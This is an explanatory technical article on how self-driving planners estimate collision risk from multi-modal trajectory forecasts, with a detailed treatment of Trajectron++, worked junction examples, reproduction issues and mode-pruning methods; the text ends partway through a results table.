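# Estimating collision risk from multi-modal trajectory predictions: Trajectron++ and other learned predictors in vehicle planning

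## What a planner gets from a trajectory predictor

Trajectory prediction means estimating where the road users near a car will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car, called the ego vehicle, needs this estimate because it has to commit to a path before it can observe what the traffic will do. Its neighbours are the other road users whose future paths matter to it, usually other vehicles. Today's predictors are mostly neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. For each neighbour, they output several possible futures, each with a probability, and planning software can combine those probabilities into a collision risk for each path the ego vehicle might take.

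### From sensors to steering

Driving software commonly has four main parts, which Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, list as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar scans (distance measurements by laser) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The predictor takes that list, often with a map, and forecasts how each object will move. The planner picks a path and speed for the ego vehicle, and the control part converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. This division is practical because engineers can debug or replace one part without touching the others, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. However, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous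 Driving*, warn that a predictor may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use effectively.

Many planners list candidate plans, each an ego path with its timing, and assign each plan a cost. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) describes a small planner of this type. Each candidate combines one of up to four map routes, one of seven target accelerations from −4 m/s² (hard braking) to 2 m/s², and one of three lane positions. The planner discards combinations that would break limits on speed, jerk, curvature and similar quantities, which leaves an average of about 15 candidates per scene and at most 40. It then averages each candidate's traffic cost over the possible futures, weighted by probability, and compares the results.

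The car follows only the first fraction of a second of the chosen plan before the planner starts again with fresh observations, several times a second. All of the risk calculations have to fit into the interval between plans. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 20 metres in one second, and *Fast Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Models of Agent Futures* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) calls a one-second delay unacceptable at that speed, although many other robots could tolerate it.

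Nebot and Berrio Perez trace a shift in parts of the industry from this layout to end-to-end systems, in which one network maps sensor data to driving actions. Tesla's first such system was Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024. The foundation model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still predicts other road users' behaviour, as well as generating the car's own trajectories. Separate planners also remain competitive in tests that give them accurate object positions. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a textbook planner that scores a grid of candidate paths reached 90.0 on a standard simulation benchmark, 2.8 points behind the strong rule-based planner PDM-Closed.

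### What a forecast contains

A forecast covers a fixed number of seconds ahead, typically 3 to 8, called its horizon. In the prediction challenge that *MotionLM* (2023) describes, the model receives one second of past traffic and must output six paths for each target road user, covering the next eight seconds, with a likelihood for each path. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) describes a network built at Uber that outputs 60 positions per path, one for every tenth of a second over a six-second horizon, plus a probability for each path.

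Each distinct kind of future in the forecast is a mode, and the probability attached to it is the mode probability; the mode probabilities of one neighbour sum to one. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the plainest case, a lane whose painted arrows allow both going straight and turning left. A forecast with a mode for each is multi-modal. (The same word elsewhere in robotics refers to several types of sensor, which is a different matter.)

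A bare path is still too exact, since no driver who goes straight does so along one predictable line at one predictable speed. Many predictors therefore surround each path with a bell-shaped cloud of probability at every time step. The result is a Gaussian mixture, which Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, write for the neighbour's position y as

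p(y) = w₁·N(μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂·N(μ₂, Σ₂) + … + w_K·N(μ_K, Σ_K).

K is the number of modes. For mode k, w_k is the weight, μ_k is the centre of the cloud, and Σ_k is the covariance, a small matrix that sets how wide the cloud is and in which direction it stretches. Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020) designed Trajectron++ for use with planners, and its output has this general form.

The formula separates two kinds of uncertainty. The covariance represents sensor noise and the small variations in how a driver carries out a decision already made. The weights represent uncertainty about the decision itself. Shao and colleagues also account for uncertainty about whether the model has seen enough examples of the situation to predict it well, which a single mixture leaves out. If it hasn't, the mixture's weights and components can both be wrong.

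### Why one path is not enough

A simpler predictor would output a single path per neighbour. Such a predictor is usually trained to minimise the squared distance between the predicted position and the true one, so at a junction it can predict a position that no car takes. Suppose half the cars approaching a junction in the same manner go straight and half turn left, and four seconds later the turning cars are 12 metres to the left of the others. The single position x that minimises the average squared error, 0.5·(x − 0)² + 0.5·(x − 12)², is 6 metres, midway between the two groups. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) calls this mode averaging and points out that the average path may be unsafe, or impossible for a vehicle to drive.

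The failure is harder to spot when the odds are unequal. If 95% of the cars go straight and 5% turn, the best single prediction is 0.6 metres to the left, which looks like an ordinary car keeping slightly to one side of its lane. That forecast omits the turn, as does one that reports only the most likely path.

When Cui and colleagues had their network predict a single path, it averaged the possibilities, placing the path roughly midway between going straight and turning right. With two modes, it predicted those as separate paths. A third mode added a left turn at lower probability, and a fourth split the straight path into a fast and a slow version. The error six seconds ahead fell from 4.14 metres with one path to 2.33 metres with three. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counts only the closest of the predicted paths. The scoring also ignores any path with a probability below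 0.2, so a correctly predicted turn at 0.05 would not count.

A network that can predict several modes may not use them all. In the same experiments, a simpler training rule with two, three or four modes gave errors between 4.13 and 4.17 metres, no better than a single path, because only one of the modes was a sensible prediction. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) found this kind of mode collapse in two leading predictors and reported that they sometimes mispredicted how two vehicles would interact, even just before the interaction became inevitable. *LAMP* (2026) reports that low-probability trajectories are also more prone to leave the lane or the road, which makes them less reliable for a planner.

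### Collision risk, calibration and two kinds of test

The collision risk of a candidate plan is the probability that the ego vehicle, following that plan, hits a neighbour within the horizon. To compute this, Wang and colleagues draw an ellipse around the ego vehicle, calculate the probability that the neighbour enters it under each mode, and add up the results, weighted by the mode probabilities. Risk defined this way does not include severity, so a scrape and a head-on crash count the same.

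Such a number is useful only if the probabilities behind it are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted. If a predictor gives a turn a probability of 0.05 on ten thousand occasions, about five hundred turns should follow. Shah and colleagues apply the same idea to the clouds by counting how many true futures fall inside the region that should contain a given share of them. A predictor is overconfident if its clouds are too narrow for its actual errors, and underconfident if they are too wide. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes a recall of Zoox robotaxi software to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour.

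Researchers test planners in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows the recorded human drive whatever the planner outputs, and the score measures how close the planner's path came to the human one. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the ego vehicle along the planner's own path, so an early mistake affects the rest of the drive. The surrounding traffic may follow its recorded paths or, in a reactive version, respond to the ego vehicle.

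An open-loop score is weak evidence of how a planner will drive, because open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) compared UrbanDriver, a network trained to imitate human drivers, with a simple rule that follows the lane centre and adjusts speed to the gap ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored 0.90 in the open-loop test and the rule 0.30. In closed loop with reactive traffic, the rule scored 0.76 and the network 0.67. The reactive traffic followed much the same rule, which may have raised the rule's score, but the rule also scored higher with replayed traffic, 0.73 to 0.68.

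### Four datasets

Most experiments on forecasts and risk use a few public datasets of recorded real traffic. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is small but has very rich sensor data. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), are much larger and were built for forecasting. nuPlan (Karnchanachari and colleagues) was built to test planners and includes a simulator.

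| Dataset | Size | Where | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | Boston, Singapore | Data from cameras, radar and lidar, with 3D boxes around objects |
| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s (763 h) | Six US cities | Object tracks and maps; 5 s of history, 6 s to forecast |
| Waymo Open Motion | Over 100,000 scenes of 20 s (574 h) | Six US cities | Object tracks and maps, with interacting pairs labelled; 8 s to forecast |
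| nuPlan | 1,282 h | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Object tracks, maps, traffic lights; open-loop and closed-loop tests |

The two large forecasting datasets are, by design, not representative of ordinary driving. Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles mostly drive straight at constant speed, so they searched a far larger archive for interactions such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. Wilson and colleagues likewise selected unusual and crowded scenes. This gives a predictor more turns to learn from, but it also makes turning cars more common in the data than on an ordinary day. A network that learns its mode probabilities from such data may therefore overestimate how likely cars are to turn.

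### An oncoming car at a junction

Cui and colleagues used 240 hours of driving data recorded in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, and their test cases give a base rate for turns in ordinary driving. In those cases, 95% of road users went roughly straight, and the rest split evenly between left and right turns.

In this example, an ego vehicle is about to drive straight through a junction as a car approaches from the opposite side. The predictor gives two modes for the oncoming car, going straight with probability 0.95 and turning across the ego lane with probability 0.05. The 0.95 matches the base rate for the road as a whole, although the share of turning cars would probably be higher at a real junction. The planner can keep the ego vehicle's speed (plan A) or ease off (plan B). The collision probabilities are invented for illustration.

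| | If the car goes straight (0.95) | If the car turns (0.05) | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, keep speed | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 0.0202 |
| Plan B, ease off | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |

Plan A, which keeps speed, has a collision risk of 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02019. Plan B, which eases off, has a risk of 0.00019 + 0.001 = 0.00119. Plan A is about 17 times as risky, and 99% of its risk comes from the mode with a 5% chance. If the forecast included only the most likely path, both plans would have a risk of 0.0002, and the planner would have no safety reason to slow down.

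The risk therefore depends almost wholly on the mode that the data support least. Doubling the collision probability for the car going straight would raise plan A's total by less than 1%. Raising the probability of the turn from 0.05 to 0.10 would nearly double the total, to 0.0402, and lowering it to 0.01 would cut the total to 0.0042. Overestimating that probability makes the planner brake for turns that rarely happen, while underestimating it can make the planner drive into a car that does turn. The path of the turn matters as much as its probability, because the 0.4 chance of collision during a turn depends on where and when the car crosses the lane. Predictors are less accurate on turns. The three-mode network of Cui and colleagues, in the version that handled turns best, missed the true position after six seconds by an average of 2.21 metres for road users going straight, 4.10 metres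 for left turns and 5.17 metres for right turns.

The predictor produces a distribution over future trajectories, which the planner's designers must reduce to a few modes without discarding the dangerous ones. The planner then estimates each candidate plan's probability of collision, often from random samples, which take computing time. Engineers check the predicted probabilities against recorded outcomes and correct them where they are off. The planner uses these probabilities to choose a plan, and driving tests show whether its choices avoid collisions.

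## How Trajectron++ produces its forecasts

Trajectron++ is a neural network for trajectory prediction that Salzmann and colleagues developed at Stanford University. For each nearby road user, it assigns probabilities to 25 possible behaviours and computes a Gaussian distribution over positions for each behaviour at every time step. A planner can compute risk directly from the resulting Gaussian mixture. Other networks have since surpassed its accuracy, but researchers were still building on it in 2026.

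### The scene as a graph

The model treats a traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node and belongs to a class, such as car or pedestrian. An arrow from road user i to road user j means that i may influence what j does. The model draws that arrow whenever

‖p_i − p_j‖ ≤ d_j,

where p_i and p_j are the two positions on the ground and d_j is the distance over which road users of j's class take notice of others.

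The arrows have a direction because one road user can influence another without being influenced in return. A driver looks much farther ahead than a pedestrian. Suppose the range is 30 metres for cars and 10 metres for pedestrians. If a car and a pedestrian are 20 metres apart, the model draws an arrow from the pedestrian to the car but none from the car to the pedestrian. It then takes the pedestrian into account when forecasting the car's path, but not the reverse.

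Distance is a rough measure of how much one agent influences another. A rule based on distance can connect a car to a pedestrian behind a wall and leave out a vehicle 35 metres away that is closing fast. Salzmann and colleagues accepted this because more refined rules usually require building the complete graph first, which takes extra computing time.

### Encoding history, neighbours and map

For each road user, the network compresses the relevant information into one list of numbers, the scene vector. Part of this vector comes from an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The LSTM condenses the road user's current and past positions and velocities into 32 numbers.

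Because the number of neighbours varies, the model sums the states of all neighbours of each class. The sum has the same number of dimensions for one pedestrian or twenty, but its values still reflect how many there are. A smaller LSTM processes these sums over time. An attention module then merges the classes into a single influence vector, using learned weights that depend on the scene.

*Smooth-Trajectron++* (Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov, 2023) modified this module to penalise rapid changes in the attention weights, on the theory that drivers' attention does not jump around. On nuScenes, the error in vehicle forecasts three seconds ahead fell by up to 9% compared with the paper's own run of the original model. On a dataset of motorway traffic, where nearly all neighbours belong to one class, the penalty did not consistently improve forecasts.

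Trajectron++ takes the map as an image. It crops the area around the road user, rotates it to match the direction of travel, and passes it through a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The map can be a simple grid of obstacles or a stack of layers that mark features such as pavements, road boundaries and crossings. The model combines the network's output with the history and influence vectors to form the scene vector.

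### Twenty-five behaviours

A single scene vector has to lead to several different futures. Trajectron++ handles this with a hidden variable z that can take 25 values, each standing for one broad kind of behaviour. If x is the observed scene and y the road user's future path, the forecast is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over the 25 values of z.

One part of the network computes p(z | x), the probability of each behaviour z in the scene. Another computes p(y | x, z), the distribution over future paths given that behaviour. Together they form a Gaussian mixture, with p(z | x) as the mode probabilities.

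The values get their meanings from training, not from labels such as "left turn" or "braking" assigned in advance. Researchers find out what each value represents by drawing sample paths from it. Some values may have almost no weight, and several may describe variants of one manoeuvre. For the oncoming car at the junction, suppose values 3, 8 and 20 represent going straight at different speeds, with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and value 11 represents the turn across the ego lane, with a weight of 0.05. The other 21 values have weights near zero.

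### From controls to positions

The decoder, another recurrent network, takes the scene vector and one value of z and generates the forecast step by step. At each step it outputs a Gaussian over controls, which determine how the road user moves, rather than over positions. The controls are the acceleration a and turning rate ω for a vehicle, and the velocity for a pedestrian.

The model then converts controls into positions with equations of motion. For vehicles it uses a unicycle model, which describes the vehicle by its position (x, y), heading φ and speed v:

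dx/dt = v·cos φ, dy/dt = v·sin φ, dφ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a.

A vehicle in this model moves only in the direction it is pointing, so it cannot slide sideways in the forecast. A bicycle model, with a steered front wheel, would be more realistic, but it also needs the wheelbase, the centre of mass and the steering angle, which are hard to estimate from outside the vehicle.

Suppose the oncoming car approaches at 6 m/s. In the mode for going straight, with average controls of zero, it is 18 metres ahead of where it started after three seconds. In the turning mode, with a steady turning rate of 0.5 radians per second, it follows a circle of radius 12 metres. After three seconds it has turned 86 degrees and is 12.0 metres ahead and 11.2 metres to the side of where it started.

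The spread of the cloud grows along the way. If Σ is the covariance of the vehicle's state and Σ_u that of the controls, each step gives

Σ_new = F·Σ·Fᵀ + G·Σ_u·Gᵀ.

F and G contain the rates at which the new state changes with the old state and with the controls, respectively. The formula is exact for pedestrians, whose equations are linear, but approximate for vehicles, because the model replaces the sine and cosine in their equations with linear approximations near the current state.

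Suppose the standard deviation is 1 m/s² for acceleration and 0.1 radians per second for turning rate at every half-second step. For the car going straight, the standard deviation of the predicted position is then 0.40 metres along the road and 0.24 metres across it after one second, and 2.1 and 1.3 metres after three seconds. An error in turning rate changes the car's heading, which carries it farther off its line at every later step. If the turning rate is very uncertain, the true distribution of positions curves into an arc, and the model's ellipse fits it poorly.

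### How training sets the weights and clouds

Training uses recorded traffic, in which the true future y is available. A third part of the network, q(z | x, y), receives both the scene and its true future and assigns weights to the 25 behaviours with the benefit of hindsight. It plays no part in forecasting. For each recorded example, training maximises

Σ q(z | x, y) · log p(y | x, z) − β · KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x) ) + α · I(x; z),

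where the sum again runs over the 25 values and β and α set the strength of the second and third terms.

The first term is higher when the clouds put high probability on what happened. If the car turned, and q gives a weight of 0.8 to value 11 and 0.2 to value 3, the term is 0.8·log p(y | x, 11) + 0.2·log p(y | x, 3). Most networks with a hidden variable have to estimate this term. A continuous variable would turn the sum into an integral, which usually means averaging over random draws. Random draws of a discrete variable cause a different problem, because training traces an error back through every calculation, and the trace stops at the draw. Engineers often use an approximation called Gumbel-softmax to avoid this. Trajectron++ needs neither random draws nor Gumbel-softmax for this term, since it can run its decoder for all 25 values and add up the weighted results.

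The exact sum also handles rare behaviours better than sampling would. A value with a weight of 0.04 would be drawn about once in 25 samples, whereas the sum corrects it a little in every example. Winner-take-all training, by contrast, corrects only the predicted path closest to the true one.

The second term trains the mode probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The term pulls p(z | x), which has no access to the future, towards q. Across many similar scenes, the p(z | x) with the lowest total penalty is the average of the q distributions. If 5% of cars approaching in this way turn, and q correctly identifies which ones, the probability of the turning mode settles at 0.05. If β is 1 and α is 0, the whole expression is a lower bound on log p(y | x), and the two are equal when q is the exact distribution of z given the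 scene and its outcome.

The third term, the mutual information between scene and behaviour, is large when each scene concentrates its weight on a few values of z while the training batch as a whole uses many. Without a term like this, a network of this type can learn to ignore z, so that all 25 values produce the same average path.

### Four forms of output

The trained model can return its forecast in four forms, which give very different risk estimates for plan A in the junction example. Under plan A, the ego vehicle keeps its speed, and the collision probability is 0.0002 if the oncoming car goes straight and 0.4 if it turns.

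| Form | What the model returns | Risk of plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | One path, the centre of the most probable behaviour | Hit or miss, with no probability |
| Most likely mode | Random paths from the most probable behaviour | 0.0002 |
| Full | Random paths from all behaviours, in proportion to their weights | About 0.0202 with enough samples |
| Distribution | The weights and clouds of all 25 behaviours, as a formula | 0.0202 |

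A risk estimate can use samples drawn across all modes or the analytic distribution. If a driver is most likely to go straight, samples from the most likely mode include only small variations in how the driver does so. These samples look like a full range of possibilities, but they omit a possible turn, just as a single path would.

The most probable value of z may not belong to the most probable manoeuvre, because training can split one manoeuvre across several values. For example, if 24 values equally shared a 0.95 probability of going straight, each would have a probability of about 0.04, and a single value for turning, with a probability of 0.05, would be the most probable.

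Full samples are the easiest form to use because the planner only has to count how many sampled paths hit the ego vehicle, but few of them will include a rare turn. The analytic distribution includes the turn with the exact probability the model assigns to it. This distribution has 25 Gaussian components per time step for each neighbour, or 150 over a three-second forecast at two steps per second.

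### Conditioning on the ego vehicle's plan

Trajectron++ can also take the ego vehicle's planned path as an input. Another LSTM, which processes the plan forwards and backwards in time, adds it to the scene vector. The forecast then describes what a neighbour is likely to do if the ego vehicle follows that plan. *RESET* (Schmidt, Huissel and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is useful because a planner can estimate how its own decisions affect the traffic around it.

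In the junction example, a driver may be less willing to turn in front of a car that keeps its speed than in front of one that slows. Suppose the probability of the turn is 0.03 under plan A and 0.10 under plan B. With the same collision probabilities as before, the risk is 0.0122 for plan A and 0.0022 for plan B. Plan A is still riskier, but by a factor of about 6 instead of 17. A planner that relies too heavily on such reactions can end up counting on other drivers to give way.

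Salzmann and colleagues tested this option on nuScenes by giving the model the ego vehicle's recorded path. The final error of the most likely path three seconds ahead fell from 1.09 to 0.81 metres. The negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what happened, barely changed (−1.76 without the plan and −1.75 with it; lower is better). The plan therefore mostly improved the central path, but a risk estimate depends on the whole distribution. The recorded path may also reveal what a neighbouring vehicle did next, since the ego driver may have braked because that vehicle was about to turn. A planner testing hypothetical paths would not have that information.

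Conditioning the forecast on the plan also multiplies the computation. A planner with 15 candidate plans needs 15 forecasts for each neighbour, several times a second. The model can reuse its summaries of history and map, but it must recompute the weights and clouds for every candidate. *MATS* (2020) avoids this repetition by forecasting linear equations of motion that include the ego vehicle's controls as a variable, so a planner can insert any plan without running the network again. However, the most likely vehicle path from *MATS* ended 2.20 metres from the true position after three seconds, compared with 1.14 metres for Trajectron++.

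### The original results and later reruns

The nuScenes data is labelled twice a second, so a three-second forecast has six steps. Salzmann and colleagues trained Trajectron++ to forecast three seconds ahead and tested it up to four. They compared its most likely path with a constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed and heading. The final error for vehicles at three seconds was 1.14 metres for Trajectron++ and 1.70 metres for constant velocity. The best earlier network in the comparison had an error of 1.23 metres, after a deduction to offset its object detector's errors.

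The equations of motion contributed most of the improvement. Adding them to a version that output velocities lowered the three-second error from 1.25 to 1.13 metres and the negative log-likelihood from 0.37 to −1.67. That drop of about 2 in negative log-likelihood means the probability density at the true position was roughly eight times higher, averaged on a logarithmic scale. In one scene, the version without the equations predicted that the car would cut a turn short and enter oncoming traffic.

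The map reduced obstacle collisions in pedestrian forecasts much more than it reduced off-road vehicle forecasts. On the ETH University scene, a recording of pedestrians with a simple obstacle map, Salzmann and colleagues drew 2,000 sample paths and counted how many ran into an obstacle. The share fell from 4.6% without the map to 1.0% with it, and from 21.5% to 4.9% for pedestrians close to an obstacle. On the nuScenes roads, the share of three-second vehicle forecasts that left the road fell only from 3.2% to 2.8%.

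Westerhout and colleagues used the public code and the settings in the original article, but their errors on nuScenes vehicles were much larger than the published ones.

| Seconds ahead | Constant velocity, as published | Trajectron++, as published | Trajectron++, rerun by Westerhout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 m | 0.07 m | 0.43 m |
| 2 | 0.89 m | 0.45 m | 1.17 m |
| 3 | 1.70 m | 1.14 m | 2.32 m |
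| 4 | 2.73 m | 2.20 m | 3.87 m |

They did not find the cause, but suggested that it might be a different version of nuScenes, mismatched settings or a mistake during reproduction. For the pedestrian datasets, *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) reports that the original figures were wrong because of a data-snooping bug. *MGF* (2024) traces the problem to the code's use of np.gradient, a standard numerical function that estimates the velocity at each moment from the positions just before and just after it. The "current" velocity given to the model therefore contained information about the next position. Scores get worse once the code is corrected.

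A leak like this would inflate the measured accuracy of the shortest forecasts most, and the gap in the table is proportionally widest at one second. The bug may therefore have affected the nuScenes results too, but this pattern doesn't prove it. The ETH map comparison probably still holds, because the bug would affect the versions with and without the map alike.

In a more recent test, Kim and Kong (2026), in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates*, used the version conditioned on the ego plan and measured a final error of 1.86 metres after three seconds, which falls between the earlier figures. Averaged over the path, the error was 0.90 metres, about a quarter lower than the 1.18 metres for constant velocity. Trajectron++ beats constant velocity on clean data, but its published errors are a poor guide to what a new user will get.

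Kim and Kong also generated five simple paths for each vehicle: steady driving, accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. In 77% of the 19,405 test cases, at least one of the five was closer to the vehicle's actual path than Trajectron++'s most likely path was, although picking the best of five in hindsight is easier than forecasting.

### Clean tracks, known classes and separate forecasts

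Salzmann and colleagues trained and tested Trajectron++ on positions labelled by human annotators, but a car on the road relies on its own detector and tracker, which can misplace or lose objects. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) ran the model on tracked detections and found larger errors. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (2022), which scored detection and forecasting together, Trajectron++ did worse than a constant-velocity forecast. Most vehicles in that test were stationary or moving at a steady velocity, which made constant velocity hard to beat. Collision risk often depends most on the other vehicles, those that turn or change speed, and an average over all vehicles does not show how well a model forecasts them.

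The model also treats each road user's class label as correct. The class determines the equations of motion, the attention range and which learned networks apply. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the model forecasts the cyclist's motion as if it were a pedestrian's. HAICU, a later extension of Trajectron++, takes a probability for each class as input instead.

Trajectron++ also relies on a less obvious assumption, that each road user can be forecast separately. The scene vector contains the neighbours' past, but the model samples each car's future without checking it against the futures sampled for other cars, so two sampled paths can collide. *ScePT* (2022), a predictor that forecasts groups of interacting road users together, produced far fewer of these collisions, and almost none when its training penalised them. This matters to a planner when two neighbours' behaviours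 depend on each other. If one of two cars must yield, separate forecasts may give probability to both yielding or both going ahead.

### Transformer predictors and why Trajectron++ remains in use

The predictors that displaced Trajectron++ at the top of benchmarks, such as AgentFormer (2021) and Wayformer (2022), are mostly transformers, networks in which each element of the input can draw directly on every other element. For the nuScenes prediction challenge, which covers six seconds, *Context-Aware Timewise VAEs for Real-Time Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2023) lists the error in final position when each model predicts a single path as 9.67 metres for Trajectron++, 8.89 for the transformer AutoBots and 11.21 for constant velocity. When each model could offer several paths and only the closest counted, the errors were 5.63 metres for Trajectron++ and 3.40 for AutoBots.

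Later gains have come partly from scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving, compared with less than six hours in all of nuScenes. From five seconds of history, these models forecast the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. Much as a language model generates text, they repeatedly select each road user's next small movement from a fixed list. Each movement depends on the earlier movements of all eight, so one car's forecast can react to another's, which is not possible when each car is forecast separately.

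Baniodeh and colleagues found that training error fell predictably with more computation across 84 models of up to 118 million parameters. They then adapted models from this series to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Models trained with more computation had fewer runs that ended in a collision they caused or in progress far from the human driver's. Their open-loop errors were also lower, so the open-loop and simulated driving tests agreed, unlike in earlier comparisons. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this difference to varying only the scale of one design, whereas the earlier work compared designs that differed in many ways at once.

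These models have no short formula for the probability of a position several seconds ahead. Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 64 paths and grouped them into 12 to get a set of futures with probabilities. Trajectron++ computes its 25 weights and clouds in one pass, so researchers can test a risk formula without sampling error. It also accepts the ego vehicle's plan as an input, which many planning experiments need.

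Westerhout and colleagues chose Trajectron++ because its code is public and documented and its developers had tested it on a large driving dataset. Kim and Kong kept its weights frozen and added their five simple paths through a small extra network, which cut the average error by 14%. The same addition improved three other predictors, including AgentFormer, by 2% or less. Trajectron++ evidently makes more errors that simple physics can correct, so a planner that does badly with its forecasts might do better with a newer predictor.

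## Cutting the forecast down to a few modes

Many predictors now produce far more paths than a planner can use. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, list several that start with 64 paths per neighbour, including the transformers Wayformer and MTR. A large set covers more possible motions and makes training more stable, but the planner usually receives only five or six of these paths.

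One reason to keep only a few modes is that each added neighbour multiplies the number of combined futures. Three neighbours have 262,144 combined futures with 64 modes each, but 125 with five modes each. Planning can be slow even with a few modes. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, simulated merges with three neighbours. A planner that prepared for the four most likely predictions took 233 ms on average, compared with 36 ms for one that used only the most likely prediction. The planner's time step was 100 ms.

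Benchmarks also favour short lists. According to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), they commonly score either one path or the best of six. If a model outputs more than six, the benchmark keeps the six with the highest probabilities.

Selecting modes by probability can remove the one that contributes most to the collision risk. In the junction example, Trajectron++ gave the oncoming car three modes for going straight and one for turning across the ego lane, with a weight of 0.05. If the planner keeps only the top three, its risk estimate for plan A, which keeps speed, falls from 0.0202 to 0.0002, the same as if it used only the most likely path. Keeping five modes would preserve the turn here, but not when the predictor has split each manoeuvre into many modes.

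### Why winner-take-all training splits one behaviour

Wayformer, MTR and many similar predictors learn by winner-take-all training, which corrects only the predicted path closest to the true one. If path k is the closest, the loss for a recorded example is

−log w_k − log N(y | μ_k, Σ_k),

where y is the true path, w_k the mode's weight, μ_k its predicted path and Σ_k its covariance.

Wu and colleagues show that the second term makes this training behave like K-means clustering, a standard method for dividing points into K groups. For a given covariance, the term is a constant plus half the squared distance between y and μ_k, scaled by the covariance. Suppose path k is the closest in N similar examples, with true paths y₁ to y_N. The total loss is lowest when the differences y₁ − μ_k, …, y_N − μ_k add up to zero, which gives

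μ_k = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

The best position for a path is therefore the average of the examples assigned to it. K-means alternates between the same two steps, assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

Each extra centre lowers the k-means error, even when all the points belong to one behaviour. Suppose cars going straight end up evenly spread over 12 metres of road after three seconds because they drive at different speeds. One predicted path ending in the middle gives an average squared error of 12²/12 = 12 m². Two paths, each ending in the middle of one half, reduce it to 6²/12 = 3 m². More paths reduce it further, so training spreads many of them along the same lane. A Gaussian mixture trained on its full likelihood could cover most of this variation with one Gaussian stretched along the lane.

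The first term of the loss, −log w_k, sets the weights. Averaged over many similar examples, it is lowest when each path's weight equals the share of examples in which that path was closest to the true one. Several paths can represent the same manoeuvre, so the estimated probability of a manoeuvre is the sum of their weights.

Suppose a predictor of this kind has 64 modes for the oncoming car. Ten represent the turn, with a weight of 0.005 each, and the other 54 share the remaining 0.95, at about 0.018 each. The turn still has a total probability of 0.05, and a calculation over all 64 modes would give the correct risk for plan A, 0.0202. But the five modes with the highest weights all go straight, and together they hold only 9% of the probability. If the planner keeps only those five and rescales their weights to sum to one, it estimates plan A's risk as 0.0002.

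The weights can also change abruptly. If the recorded path lies almost midway between two predicted paths, a small shift in the recording changes which one training corrects. According to Wu and colleagues, this is why predictors assign fluctuating probabilities to nearly identical paths.

### Suppression, merging and training for five

Wu and colleagues tested four ways to get five paths from three predictors: Wayformer, MTR and EMP, a smaller and faster model. Greedy selection keeps the five paths with the highest weights. Non-maximum suppression also picks paths in order of weight, but skips any that ends within 1.2 metres of one already chosen. Merging sorts the 64 paths into five clusters by their end points and replaces each cluster with its weighted average path. The fourth method trains the predictor to output only five paths.

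The table gives the average final error of the best of the five paths (minFDE) and the miss rate. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which all five paths end farther from the true endpoint than a limit that depends on the scene.

| Predictor and data | Greedy | Suppression | Merging | Trained for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 8.29 m, 71.2% | 7.02 m, 63.7% | 3.05 m, 62.7% | 2.98 m, 58.4% |
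| MTR, nuScenes | 5.37 m, 62.3% | 4.44 m, 52.1% | 2.85 m, 53.5% | 2.94 m, 50.8% |
| EMP, nuScenes | 4.86 m, 59.6% | 4.40 m, 52.5% | 2.53 m, 50.7% | 2.45 m, 47.5% |
| Wayformer, Waymo | 10.99 m, 69.5% | 10.78 m, 68.4% | 4.97 m, 75.7% | 3.71 m, 62.4% |
| MTR, Waymo | 6.34 m, 63.4% | 5.86 m, 59.1% | 3.55 m, 60.2% | 3.39 m, 55.6% |
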